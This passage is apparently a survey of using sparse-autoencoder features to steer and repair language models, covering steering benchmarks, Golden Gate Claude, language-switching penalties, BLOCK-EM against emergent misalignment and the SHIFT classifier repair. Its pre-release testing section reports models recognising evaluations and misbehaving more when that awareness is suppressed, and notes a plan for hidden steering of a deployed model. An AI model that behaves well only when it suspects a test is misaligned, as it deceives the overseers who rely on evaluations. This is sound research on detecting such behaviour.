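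Wu and colleagues tested steering methods at 14 strengths. With every method, the model followed its instructions less well as the strength rose. In the later layers, the intended concept kept becoming more prominent. In the earlier layers, its prominence rose and then fell, so beyond a certain strength both scores got worse.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives example answers from a steered Gemma 2 9B. In a mild case, the model was steered with an alcohol feature and asked how to say "good evening" in French. It correctly answered "Bonsoir", then reminded the user to drink responsibly. In a severe case, a user asked for a picture of a house made of text characters, and a feature labeled "training" caused the model to build most of the house from the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth. The best steering strength differed between features, so Jørgensen and Hansen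 chose it separately for each one. They tried 20 strengths with 20 answers each, or 400 answers per feature, and scored each chosen strength on a separate set of answers.

An edit also has to be repeated throughout the answer to sustain its effect, according to Morise. He added a steering vector, a weighted sum of decoder directions, to a single token's activation at a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and used further SAEs to track the change. It was still visible at all four of the later layers he checked, but very little of it seemed to carry over to the next token.

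### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known steered model is a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic put online for 24 hours in May 2024. When its researchers had earlier clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum in their experiments, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The public version behaved similarly. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. It first suggested "Golden Gate" when the programmer Simon Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, he reports in *Golden Gate Claude* (2024).

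Anthropic called the edit "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations, and contrasted it with fine-tuning and with an instruction to pretend to be a bridge. The edit was precise inside the model, where the researchers moved activations along one direction at one layer, but its effect on behavior was broad. The model mentioned the bridge in most of its answers, relevant or not, because the researchers had clamped the feature far above its normal range on every token.

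The demonstration was meant to be visible in every answer, and it showed thousands of people that a feature's label could predict what the feature does. It gave no evidence that changing a feature could correct wrong answers while leaving the others alone, as a repair must. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) described these early experiments as qualitative and followed them with measurements, including of lost capabilities.

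### Steering in tests before release

Anthropic has since put steering to a less visible use, investigating how its own models behave. With each new model it publishes a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was the first to draw on tools from interpretability research. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic tried out SAE features, among other methods, as practical tools for these investigations.

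One reason to change features is to deal with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested will pass the test and misbehave afterwards. So testers look for the internal representation of being tested, suppress it while the model runs, repeat the test and compare the results. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppression modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behavior in that model, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse, and had limited effects on other tests.

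Anthropic offered two readings of this result. Opus 4.6 might be more willing to help with misuse outside tests than it appeared in the ordinary ones. Alternatively, the model might recognize misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test. In that case, it would do the same with real requests, and the suppression had disabled a safeguard. Mowshowitz thought it should not be hard to find out which reading was right. He also reports that steering made the model less likely to mention that it might be in a test, but had less effect on awareness it did not state. If so, the suppression was incomplete, and the true difference may be larger than the tests showed.

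Anthropic's phrase "evaluation awareness representations" could cover dense steering as well as SAE features, so the result is not clear evidence for SAEs. Their role is better documented for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of Anthropic's methods, describes an SAE trained at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its features included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic used gradient attribution to find the features that mattered to a given action. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic also examined the effects of suppressing unspoken evaluation awareness. Anthropic used the same kind of analysis on Opus 4.7 later that month.

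Used this way, steering is more like debugging than repair. A programmer may change a variable in a paused program to see what the program would do, then discard the change. An edit that lasts only for a test cannot harm users, but its side effects still matter because testers can mistake them for the answer to their question, as in the second reading of the Opus 4.6 result.

Anthropic also planned to steer a deployed model. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the first version of its *System Card* (2026) described safeguards against using the model to develop frontier AI. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic would alter users' queries and steer the model without telling them in a narrow set of cases. After a strong public reaction, the company dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, and such requests now go visibly to an older model. It is unclear whether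 the steering would have used SAE features. But the episode points to a general problem with run-time edits, since users cannot see them and may mistake a steered answer for the best the model can do.

### Scoring steering against simpler methods

Developers can already change a model's output by prompting it, fine-tuning it or using dense steering. Training an SAE is therefore worth the trouble only if changing features has some advantage over these methods.

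In 2024, Templeton and colleagues made a first, informal comparison of feature steering and dense steering. They took seven cases in which feature steering had worked and computed a dense direction for each from a few examples with and without the concept. In two cases, the dense direction worked about as well as the feature. In the other five, including sycophancy and code errors, only the feature was useful. The choice of cases and the small number of examples both favored features, and the researchers expected that dense steering might match or beat feature steering with more examples.

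Wu and colleagues tested that expectation on a much larger scale with AxBench. They took 500 concepts from the published feature labels for each of four SAEs, two for Gemma 2 2B and two for Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, they gave the steered model ten ordinary instructions, using five to choose the strength and five for the final score. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: how well it incorporated the concept (c), how well it related to the instruction (i), and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

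score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any grade is 0, the score is 0. The answer about "Bonsoir" and responsible drinking received 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its score is 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. In another of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, a user asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and a model steered with a China feature recommended the Forbidden City. That answer received 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0, although an ordinary average would have given it 1.

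The choice of mean matters because the two easiest ways to fail are steering too hard and not steering at all. An unedited model that answers perfectly and never mentions the concept would get grades of 0, 2 and 2. Its ordinary average would be 1.33, better than many answers that do what the test asks, but its harmonic mean would be 0.

These are the average scores that Wu and colleagues report:

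| Method | How it works | Score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Puts an instruction to include the concept before the user's request | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | Trains all the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction per concept | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Dense steering along the average difference between examples with and without the concept | 0.239 |
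| SAE, by addition | Adds the feature's decoder direction | 0.165 |
| SAE, by clamping | Fixes the feature's activation | 0.088 |

An answer that avoids a 0 on all three questions scores at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about one answer in six scored above 0. The rest got a 0 on the concept, the instruction or fluency. Prompting did better on the larger model, at about 1.07, while SAEs barely improved. Clamping scored about twice as high on the larger model as on the smaller one but still lower than addition, and the one-sided clamp made no significant difference.

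The SAEs had one advantage in that they needed no examples of the concept, whereas the trained methods and the difference in means used up to 144. But generating and training on 144 examples cost less than a cent per concept, so the saving is small for someone who already knows which concept they want. Wu and colleagues argue that the low scores partly reflect bad labels, because automatic labeling tends to describe the tokens that activate a feature and miss more abstract concepts.

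AxBench also measures only how well a method can add a concept to an answer, whereas most repairs have to remove something. Wu and colleagues mention one earlier test of removal, in which Karvonen and others used SAE features to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) in its code. No competing method did better than the SAE features on one measure without doing worse on another.

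### Better-chosen features

Arad and colleagues had already raised the SAE scores on AxBench by discarding features that had little effect on the output. In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen also replaced the feature labels, using topic tags such as "baseball" instead of descriptions written by a language model. The tags came from 11 forums on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. For each feature and tag, Jørgensen and Hansen checked how well they could predict the tag from the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active. They dropped rare tags, as well as features with low output scores, and kept the 50 best pairs.

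They steered Gemma 2 9B by clamping these features at two layers. For several forums, the average score was about the same as LoRA's. Wu and colleagues had reported about 0.6 for LoRA on this model and 0.14 to 0.19 for the original SAE features. Prompting still scored higher. An average of 0.6 means that at least 40% of answers got a 0 on at least one of the three questions.

Part of the improvement came from easier concepts. A tag such as "baseball" is simpler than many automatic labels, and prompting also scored higher when Jørgensen and Hansen used the new tags. They argue that easier concepts cannot explain the whole improvement, because on the concept grade alone, the gap between features and prompting mostly closed with the new tags but remained wide with the old labels. They also suggest that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all features, but the AxBench paper describes choosing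 a strength for each concept, so this probably accounts for little of the difference.

To their surprise, the output score contributed only modestly. Features that closely matched a human tag usually also produced that topic, even when nobody had directly checked their effect on the output. At least for topics, this is more encouraging than Arad and colleagues' results for an engineer who searches by label. It may not apply to flattery or carelessness, which are not topics and which people do not use as tags for their posts.

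The procedure also starts from the features and keeps the concepts that fit them best. An engineer who starts from a fault cannot choose the concept this way and has to use whatever features the dictionary contains. The method did not work in every case, as Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a public set of SAEs. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and think this makes it less useful in production than in research.

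The grades are somewhat uncertain. When a feature labeled "spain" made the model write a code comment in Spanish, the judge gave the output 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students graded some answers more generously than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favored one method over another.

### What prompting cannot do

Steering sometimes works better than prompting. Morise tested whether a model could be made to ask a particular kind of question about a topic, such as one about causes, alternatives or the scope of a claim. He steered Gemma 2 9B with combinations of 100 features and counted how often another model recognized the intended kind. Steering beat a written instruction for five of the seven kinds. The largest gap was for questions about scope, where steering at the better of two layers succeeded 92.5% of the time and the instruction 25.5%. The comparison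 gives steering an advantage, because Morise reports its best result over many strengths, and rewording the instruction a few times might have helped a good deal. Still, some behaviors are evidently hard to describe to a model and easier to show it with examples, which his method uses to compute the edit.

Users can also counteract a prompt by adding text of their own, as they do when they try to talk a model out of its safeguards. They cannot remove a steering vector this way, although they may still find a request that succeeds in spite of it. Morise steered Llama 3.1 8B with ten features while it answered prompts meant to get around its safeguards, and the model's average grade for harmlessness rose from 4.47 to 4.86 out of 5, with no loss of fluency. Only four of the ten features were clearly connected with safety or refusal. The other six were active on phrases such as "It's important"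 and "Thank you for sharing", so an engineer who searched the labels for "harm" would have missed them.

In debugging, steering is most useful for testing an explanation. If a model talks about baseball when an engineer raises one feature and changes nothing else, that is evidence about the feature. Had the model been told to talk about baseball, its response would show only that it can follow the instruction. The tests for evaluation awareness depend on this kind of control, because an instruction to ignore the possibility of a test would bring up the subject that the testers want to suppress.

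## Using features to change the weights

Steering works only while software keeps applying it. People who download the weights of an open model and run them with ordinary tools get the model without the repair, and a company that runs the model itself has to execute extra code on every token. Developers may therefore prefer to train the repair into the weights. Training can also teach a model when a change should apply, whereas steering that suppresses Chinese on every token hinders users who want answers in Chinese. But a developer can undo a trained-in repair only by returning to the old weights, which also undoes everything else the training added.

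### From stray Chinese text to a training loss

Multilingual models sometimes slip into a language the user did not ask for. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the report that accompanies the Qwen team's SAEs, describes how the team diagnosed and fixed this fault. In its example, a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese text into its answer to an English prompt. The researchers ranked the SAE's features by their activation on that answer and found a highly active one for Chinese, number 6159. When they suppressed it, the model answered entirely in English. A feature that responds to Chinese is an obvious candidate when the fault is unwanted Chinese text, but ranking by activation is a poor guide to many other faults.

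Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) had already gathered broader evidence in *SASFT*, the paper that introduced the team's training method. They collected answers in which five models had switched unexpectedly to Chinese, and tracked the Chinese feature's pre-activation, the value that the encoder computes before it sets low values to zero. The pre-activation rose over the tokens before the first Chinese one. They then subtracted a multiple of the feature's decoder direction from the final layer's activation at the token just before the switch. Larger multiples prevented more switches, while subtracting an English feature made little difference.

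They already knew where each switch would occur, whereas a deployed system would have to predict the switch or edit every token. Deng and colleagues add that an edit to the final layer alone has to be large, because language features also exist in earlier layers. They also say that large edits, or edits to several layers, can damage the model's other abilities.

They therefore turned the features into a training penalty. For each feature, they subtracted its average activation on other languages from its average activation on Chinese. They kept the two features with the largest difference in each of the last two layers, and fine-tuned the model to minimize

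L = L_CE + λ L_reduce

L_CE is the ordinary fine-tuning loss (cross-entropy), which is low when the model gives the training answers a high probability. As in the SAE's own loss, λ sets the strength of the penalty. L_reduce is the average, over text in every language j except Chinese, of

Σₛ ReLU(pₛ(x) − αₛⱼ)

Here pₛ(x) = eₛ · x + aₛ is the pre-activation of Chinese feature s, and αₛⱼ is its average on text in language j, which the researchers measured beforehand. If that average is −3 for Thai, a Thai token with a pre-activation of −4 adds nothing to the loss, and one with a pre-activation of −1 adds 2. The loss excludes Chinese text, so the model can still use the features when it should write Chinese.

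A simpler threshold of zero would miss the token at −1, although its pre-activation is well above normal for Thai. Deng and colleagues tried the zero threshold on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where it cut the share of answers that switched to Chinese from 0.81% to 0.49%. The version with averages cut it to 0.22%.

### How much the penalty helped

The researchers began with base models, which predict text but have not yet been trained as assistants. For the Chinese test, they fine-tuned each model on about 210,000 examples, nearly half in English and nearly half in Chinese. They collected 27,568 answers to prompts in Arabic, Thai and Vietnamese, and counted any that contained a Chinese character as a failure. The comparison model had the same fine-tuning without the penalty. The experiment therefore shows how to make a fault rarer while building an assistant, which differs a little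 from repairing a finished one.

A further comparison used a penalty that needs no SAE. It directly lowers the probability of every token that belongs to the unwanted language. The Russian and Korean tests followed the same plan with their own training data and prompts. These are the shares of answers that switched:

| Model and unwanted language | Ordinary fine-tuning | Token penalty | Feature penalty |
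|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, Chinese | 0.81% | 0.53% | 0.22% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Russian | 0.19% | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Korean | 0.36% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3 8B, Chinese | 0.96% | 0.70% | 0.66% |
| Qwen3 8B, Russian | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.07% |
| Qwen3 8B, Korean | 0.43% | 0.23% | 0.07% |

The feature penalty did best in every row. Across five models, three languages and two sizes of dataset, it more than halved language switching in 23 of 30 comparisons. But switching to Chinese, the problem the Qwen team started with, fell by 72% in the smaller model and only 31% in the larger one. In the larger model, the feature penalty beat the token penalty by 0.04 percentage points, or about 11 answers out of 27,568. The gap was wider after training on a smaller dataset of 110,000 examples, where the rate was 0.62% with the feature penalty and 0.76% with the token penalty.

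The Qwen team concludes that suppressing the features "does not compromise general multilingual competence", but its table shows some losses. The 1.7B model lost 2.1 points on MGSM, a test of school mathematics in several languages. The 8B model lost 2.1 points on the exam questions of MMLU and 2.9 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, but gained 2.4 on a programming test. Other methods caused similar or worse changes, and the token penalty lowered the 8B model's HellaSwag score by 8 points. The feature penalty was thus no more harmful than the other methods, though a developer who cared about the small model's mathematics would want to rerun the training before accepting the claim.

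The benchmark scores also come from the models the team trained on the smaller dataset, where switching to Chinese fell by 55% and 26%, so the scores and the 72% reduction come from different models.

### Steering a model into failure

The Qwen team used features differently to combat endless repetition, in which a model gets stuck repeating the same words. It could not reuse the penalty because the features behind the loops are also active when a model has a good reason to repeat something.

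The obvious alternative is reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, a reward function grades them, and training makes the better ones more probable. This works poorly for rare faults. If one answer in a thousand gets stuck in a loop and the model writes eight per prompt, fewer than 1% of the groups contain a loop, and the other groups provide no training signal against looping.

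The researchers first tried steering the model to write better answers for it to learn from. Steering could not supply the exact steps of a correct solution to a reasoning problem. It also made the writing less fluent, so the model risked learning to imitate unnatural text. Neither problem matters when the steered answer serves as a bad example, because failure is easier to induce than success and training pushes the model away from the awkward text.

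To find the repetition features, the team took answers that had gone into a loop and compared each repeated token's first occurrence with its last. Because the token was the same both times, the difference in activations was more likely to come from the repetition than from the word. Adding the features' directions caused loops in normal answers, and subtracting them made loops less common in answers prone to looping. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote one answer in each group while being steered towards repetition, and the rest without steering.

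The researchers tested this on three Qwen3 models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, using about 10,000 prompts kept out of training. Looping dropped sharply early on and ended very low, while the same training without the steered answers reduced it only modestly. The researchers call the effect on benchmarks mixed. MGSM scores rose by 2.3 to 5.8 points, but scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell by 0.7 to 2.1.

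This use requires much less of a feature than a direct repair does, because the feature only has to produce the fault on demand. But it is unclear whether the method needs an SAE. The team compared it only with training without the added bad example, and a short script could also produce a looping answer by repeating one sentence a hundred times.

Features can also guide the choice of training data. In another experiment, the Qwen team looked for safety-related features that the existing examples never activated. The team had a language model write new prompts from the features' labels, and kept those that activated the intended feature. Fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on 4,000 of these examples and 4,000 real ones gave a safety accuracy of 77.75%, compared with 72.00% when the synthetic examples were not aimed at particular features. All of the gain came from harmless requests, which the model refused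 20.5% of the time instead of 36%. Harmful prompts succeeded slightly more often, 24% of the time instead of 20%.

### Blocking features during fine-tuning

The language penalty discourages a feature but does not forbid it. Casademunt and colleagues went further in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). Their method removes chosen directions from the activations during training. If d is a direction of length 1, one can remove it from an activation x with

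x′ = x − (x · d) d

Layers after this point receive nothing that the earlier layers write along d. Strengthening that signal therefore can't reduce the training loss, so training has to fit the examples in some other way. An engineer has to decide before training which concepts to remove.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, automated that choice for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of wrong financial advice, and used an SAE with about 131,000 features at layer 20 of 32 to compare the fine-tuned model with the original. Their search resembles the one that led Wang and colleagues to the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, with two changes. They considered the 250 features whose activation had fallen most as well as the 250 whose activation had risen most. They also scored each feature on how well it could realign the misaligned model, in addition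 to how far it could misalign the original. They selected the 20 best features.

They then started again from the original model and repeated the fine-tuning with an added penalty. Let zₖ be the activation of feature k in the model during training, and zₖ⁰ its activation in a frozen copy of the original on the same text. For each token of the training answers, the penalty is

Σ ReLU(zₖ − zₖ⁰)² over the features that had risen, plus Σ ReLU(zₖ⁰ − zₖ)² over those that had fallen

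If a feature that rises with misalignment has a value of 2 in the original model and 5 in the new one, it adds 9 to the penalty. If its value drops to 1, it adds nothing. The Qwen penalty compares a feature with its average over a whole language, whereas this penalty compares it with the original model's value at the same token, so ordinary variation between texts does not increase the penalty.

Success in this test meant that the model kept giving bad financial advice but stayed harmless elsewhere. A developer would rarely want that outcome, but it shows whether the penalty stops the behavior from spreading or simply prevents learning. Without the penalty, 40% of answers to 29 new test prompts were misaligned. At λ = 1,000 the share fell to 21%, with hardly any incoherent answers. At λ = 100,000 it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. With the layers above the penalty frozen,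 misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed close to its normal level.

An engineer using this method must first produce a misaligned model to find the features. The 20 features from the financial model also worked in other domains, such as bad legal advice and insecure code, so the search does not have to be repeated for every dataset. On average across six domains at λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by 93%, incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points, and the models' success at their assigned bad task fell by 4.14%. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the whole procedure on two other small models and got similar results.

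Their controls support the claim that these particular features matter:

- Penalizing 20 random features did not reduce misalignment.
- Choosing the 20 features with the largest change in activation, without steering tests, gave only part of the reduction.
- Randomly swapping which features the penalty kept from rising and which it kept from falling made it much weaker.
- Penalizing fewer features also made it weaker, with a marked improvement at around 13. The three features that took the set from 10 to 13 did little by themselves, so the effect came from the group.

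A larger set of 42 features did better still, although the paper gives conflicting figures for it. At the same λ, the reported changes are a 97% fall in misalignment and a 40% rise in task performance (success at giving bad advice) in one passage, but 95% and 25% in another.

Two language models graded each answer for severity from 1 to 5, and only a 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that misalignment rates like these are sensitive to the choice of judge and threshold, and that two models with the same rate may be misaligned in entirely different ways. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the absolute percentages because the judges and threshold stayed the same.

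Ustaomeroglu and Qu also report that their method balances safety and task performance better than four simpler defenses. KL regularization penalizes any change in the model's output probabilities. Preventive steering adds the unwanted direction during training so that the weights do not have to learn to produce it. A third defense puts a request for bad behavior into the training prompts, and the fourth steers the finished model.

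Ustaomeroglu and Qu's comparison leaves out concept ablation fine-tuning and a strong rival method that needs no SAE. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, got their best overall results by mixing ordinary good examples into the training data, choosing those to which an aligned model gave a much higher probability than misaligned models did. Unlike preventive steering in reinforcement learning, this did not stop models from learning the intended task. Nobody has yet shown that blocking features works better than choosing data in this way.

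### When training continues

The figures for BLOCK-EM come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept training with the penalty, misalignment gradually returned, even at high values of λ. After two passes at λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 features had not come back, and an engineer who monitored only those features would have concluded that the repair still worked.

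The researchers considered three explanations. One was that the layers after the penalty had learned to work around it, but misalignment still returned when they froze those layers. In another test, they replaced the layer-20 activation of each newly generated token with the one the original model computed for the same text. Misalignment disappeared even though the later layers were unchanged, so the cause lay at or before layer 20.

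The remaining explanations were that the blocked features had changed meaning or that other features had taken over their role. Ustaomeroglu and Qu think a change of meaning is less likely, partly because the SAE still reconstructed the activations well. This is weak evidence, because activations can stay almost the same while the features that describe them change a lot. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning on four other tasks, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity of the activations stayed above 0.960, while that of the SAE's feature activations fell as low as 0.557.

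There is better evidence that other features took over. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search on the model that had become misaligned again, they found 20 promising features at the same layer. These averaged 14% on a score that adds the misalignment a feature can cause to the misalignment it can remove, compared with 24% for the original 20. Training with a combined set of 100 features kept misalignment consistently lower but only partly restored the protection. Adding features after each failure may work if a behavior has only a few alternative routes, but nobody knows how many this one has.

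A developer may not need to train for that long. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found that emergent misalignment appears late in fine-tuning, after the model has nearly finished learning its task. Only 2 of the 12 open models tested became misaligned consistently. In the paper's medical experiments, stopping early avoided a related fault, general untruthfulness, in 67% of cases. Stopping early takes no extra compute, but it would not have been enough for Ustaomeroglu and Qu's financial model, which reached 40% after one pass.

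### Rewards based on a model's activations

Both the language penalty and BLOCK-EM measure activations in the model being trained, so training can reduce the penalty by moving a signal elsewhere without changing what the model does. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire instead measured activations in a frozen copy of the model. The model in training writes text, the frozen copy reads it, and the copy's activations determine the reward, so the model can raise its reward only by writing different text.

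Despite the title, the method's "features" are the outputs of probes rather than SAE features. The probes are small classifiers that the researchers trained to predict a label from activations. The results are therefore evidence for training with a model's internals, but not for debugging with SAEs.

Prasad and colleagues tried to reduce hallucination, the invention of false facts, in Google's Gemma 3 12B. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims in Gemma's answers with web search, and trained probes to reproduce its judgments. When a probe flagged a claim as probably false, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes on a frozen copy of Gemma graded the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning made Gemma more likely to produce the good ones. Running the probes over 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini as the judge.

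The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, only 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims. Another 13 came from the corrections, and 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Adding the same probes and inserted corrections to the original model, without any reinforcement learning, reduced hallucinations by about 31%. Most of the benefit therefore depends on software that keeps running beside the model, which training the repair into the weights was supposed to make unnecessary.

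The side effects were small. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6 before training), so it had not simply become more cautious. Its MMLU score fell by 2 points, and its other benchmark scores changed by at most about one point. Prasad and colleagues found no sign that the model had learned to fool the probes, but they acknowledge this could change with more training.

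## Whether an edit works on new inputs

Suppose an engineer has 50 conversations in which a model praises bad business plans. The engineer traces the praise to a feature and turns that feature down by the amount that works best. The edit will almost certainly succeed on those 50 conversations, because the engineer chose it to fit them. Finding out whether it works on other inputs requires a separate test, and there are three kinds.

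The easiest test uses more prompts of the same kind, such as 50 more business plans, and catches an edit that fits only the original examples. A harder test changes the kind of prompt or its language. The last test removes the correlation between the fault and whatever usually accompanies it. If every bad plan in the collection came from a cheerful user, an edit that only makes the model cooler towards cheerful people would still pass when tested on more plans from the same source. It would fail on data where gloomy users bring bad plans just as often. But to build such data, the engineer has to suspect that cheerfulness matters.

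### A classifier that had learned the wrong cue

The most favorable result for SAE features comes from a test of this last kind. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) deliberately built a flawed classifier, then repaired it without any labeled data that could expose the flaw. They trained it only on professional biographies of male professors and female nurses, taken from a public dataset that records each person's profession and gender. On those biographies, a classifier that detects women does exactly as well as one that detects nurses, so the labels don't establish which one is intended. For the final test, they used equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

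The classifier read the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The researchers had SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer. Their repair method, which they call SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training biographies, and keep the ones that matter. This left 67 features.
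2. Inspect each feature by hand, looking at the passages that activate it most and the tokens whose probabilities change most without it. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to a person's profession. Some of these promoted words associated with women.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the edited classifier further on the same one-sided biographies.

Attribution from a single gradient can miss the effect of a very strong feature, so Marks and colleagues took gradients at ten points between each feature's current value and zero. This requires more computation, which was feasible with such a small model.

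The table gives results on the balanced biographies. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% means gender no longer helps to predict the answer. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck (a rival method) | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
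| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Because the four groups are equal in size, these figures also show how the classifier did on familiar and unfamiliar people. Let p be its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and q its accuracy on female professors and male nurses. In the familiar groups, an answer that is right about profession also matches gender. In the unfamiliar groups, an answer that is right about profession mismatches it. So

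profession = (p + q) / 2

gender = (p + 1 − q) / 2

For the original classifier, this gives a p of 99.3% and a q of 24.5%. Testing on more biographies of male professors and female nurses would have revealed almost nothing wrong. SHIFT lowered p by about 7 points, to 92.5%, and raised q by 60, to 84.5%. Further training raised these to 95.1% and 91.1%. Although that training used the same one-sided biographies that had caused the fault, the classifier did not go back to relying on gender.

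Marks and colleagues also planned to run SHIFT on neurons, but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them. Instead, they used the balanced labels to choose which 55 neurons to remove. Even with this advantage, neurons did much worse than features. When they used the same labels to choose features, average accuracy was no better than when people chose features by reading, and accuracy on the worst group was lower. For this fault, human judgment of features was as useful as labeled examples of the problem. With further training, the repaired classifier matched the ideal one on average and came within three points of it on the worst group.

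The test conditions favoured the method. The people who judged the features had planted the cue themselves, although Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove a cue without knowing it in advance. Gender is also easy to spot in a list of passages. One person can read 67 features in a day, but a fault in a large deployed model may involve thousands. Some of the fault may also sit in the reconstruction error, which held 1 to 15% of the variance even in this test. Finally, the classifier had only two possible answers, so removing a feature could only push it towards "nurse" or "professor".

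### Features that act like values and features that act like pointers

A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so the effect of the same edit can vary between contexts in far more ways. Ablation subtracts a multiple of one fixed decoder direction, but later layers combine the result with the rest of the text, so the output may change differently in each context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, July 2026) measured how much those changes vary.

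They used Gemma 2 2B and three types of SAE trained after layer 12, each with about 65,000 features. For every context in which a feature was active, they ran the rest of the model twice, once with the SAE's rebuilt activation and once with the same activation minus the feature. Both runs leave out the reconstruction error, so it cannot explain any difference between them. The researchers then compared the logits, the scores that the model gives to each token before it converts them into probabilities. The difference is a list with one number per token in the vocabulary. They scaled each list to length 1, which removes the size of the effect and keeps its direction, and computed

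C = the average of vᵢ · vₖ over all pairs of different contexts i and k

where vᵢ is the scaled list for context i. If removing the feature always changes the output in the same direction, C is 1. If the effects have nothing in common, C is about 0.

The effects of removing a feature can follow a pattern even when C is low. Suppose that in two contexts, removing a feature raises "tea" and lowers "coffee" by the same amount, and in two others it does the reverse. Of the six pairs of contexts, two have effects in the same direction and four have effects in opposite directions, so C is (2 − 4) / 6, or about −0.33, although all four effects lie on one line. Hoang and colleagues therefore also tested for opposite effects along a line, for several distinct clusters of effects, and for effects that stay within a few dimensions.

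The researchers expected the answer to depend on what the feature does, and they used the programming terms "value" and "pointer" to describe the difference. A variable in a program can hold a value, such as the number 7, or a pointer, which is the address where a value is stored. A value-like feature carries a fixed piece of information, such as a connection with Paris. A pointer-like feature helps with an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying the word that followed a phrase the last time it appeared. The researchers used a task about which country a city is in for value-like features. They used several tasks for pointer-like features: copying, looking up labels, applying rules about made-up words ("Every storpist is a stopin"), and translating single words, which also draws on what the model already knows. They counted a feature as pointer-like if it was active on at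 least 90% of the examples the model got right, across nearly all versions of the prompt.

Removing nine of the pointer-like features together cut accuracy on the label task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features that were about as active left it at 93.6% on average. But the pointer-like features rarely had a consistent effect on the output. Of 239 pointer-like cases, three pushed in one direction, three stayed within a few dimensions, and the other 233 were diffuse or fitted no pattern.

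Of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data, only 25 had effects in a single direction. About 19% had effects that stayed within a few dimensions, a far larger share than among the pointer-like features. Even so, removing a feature for France might make "Japan" more likely in one sentence and "Spanish" more likely in another.

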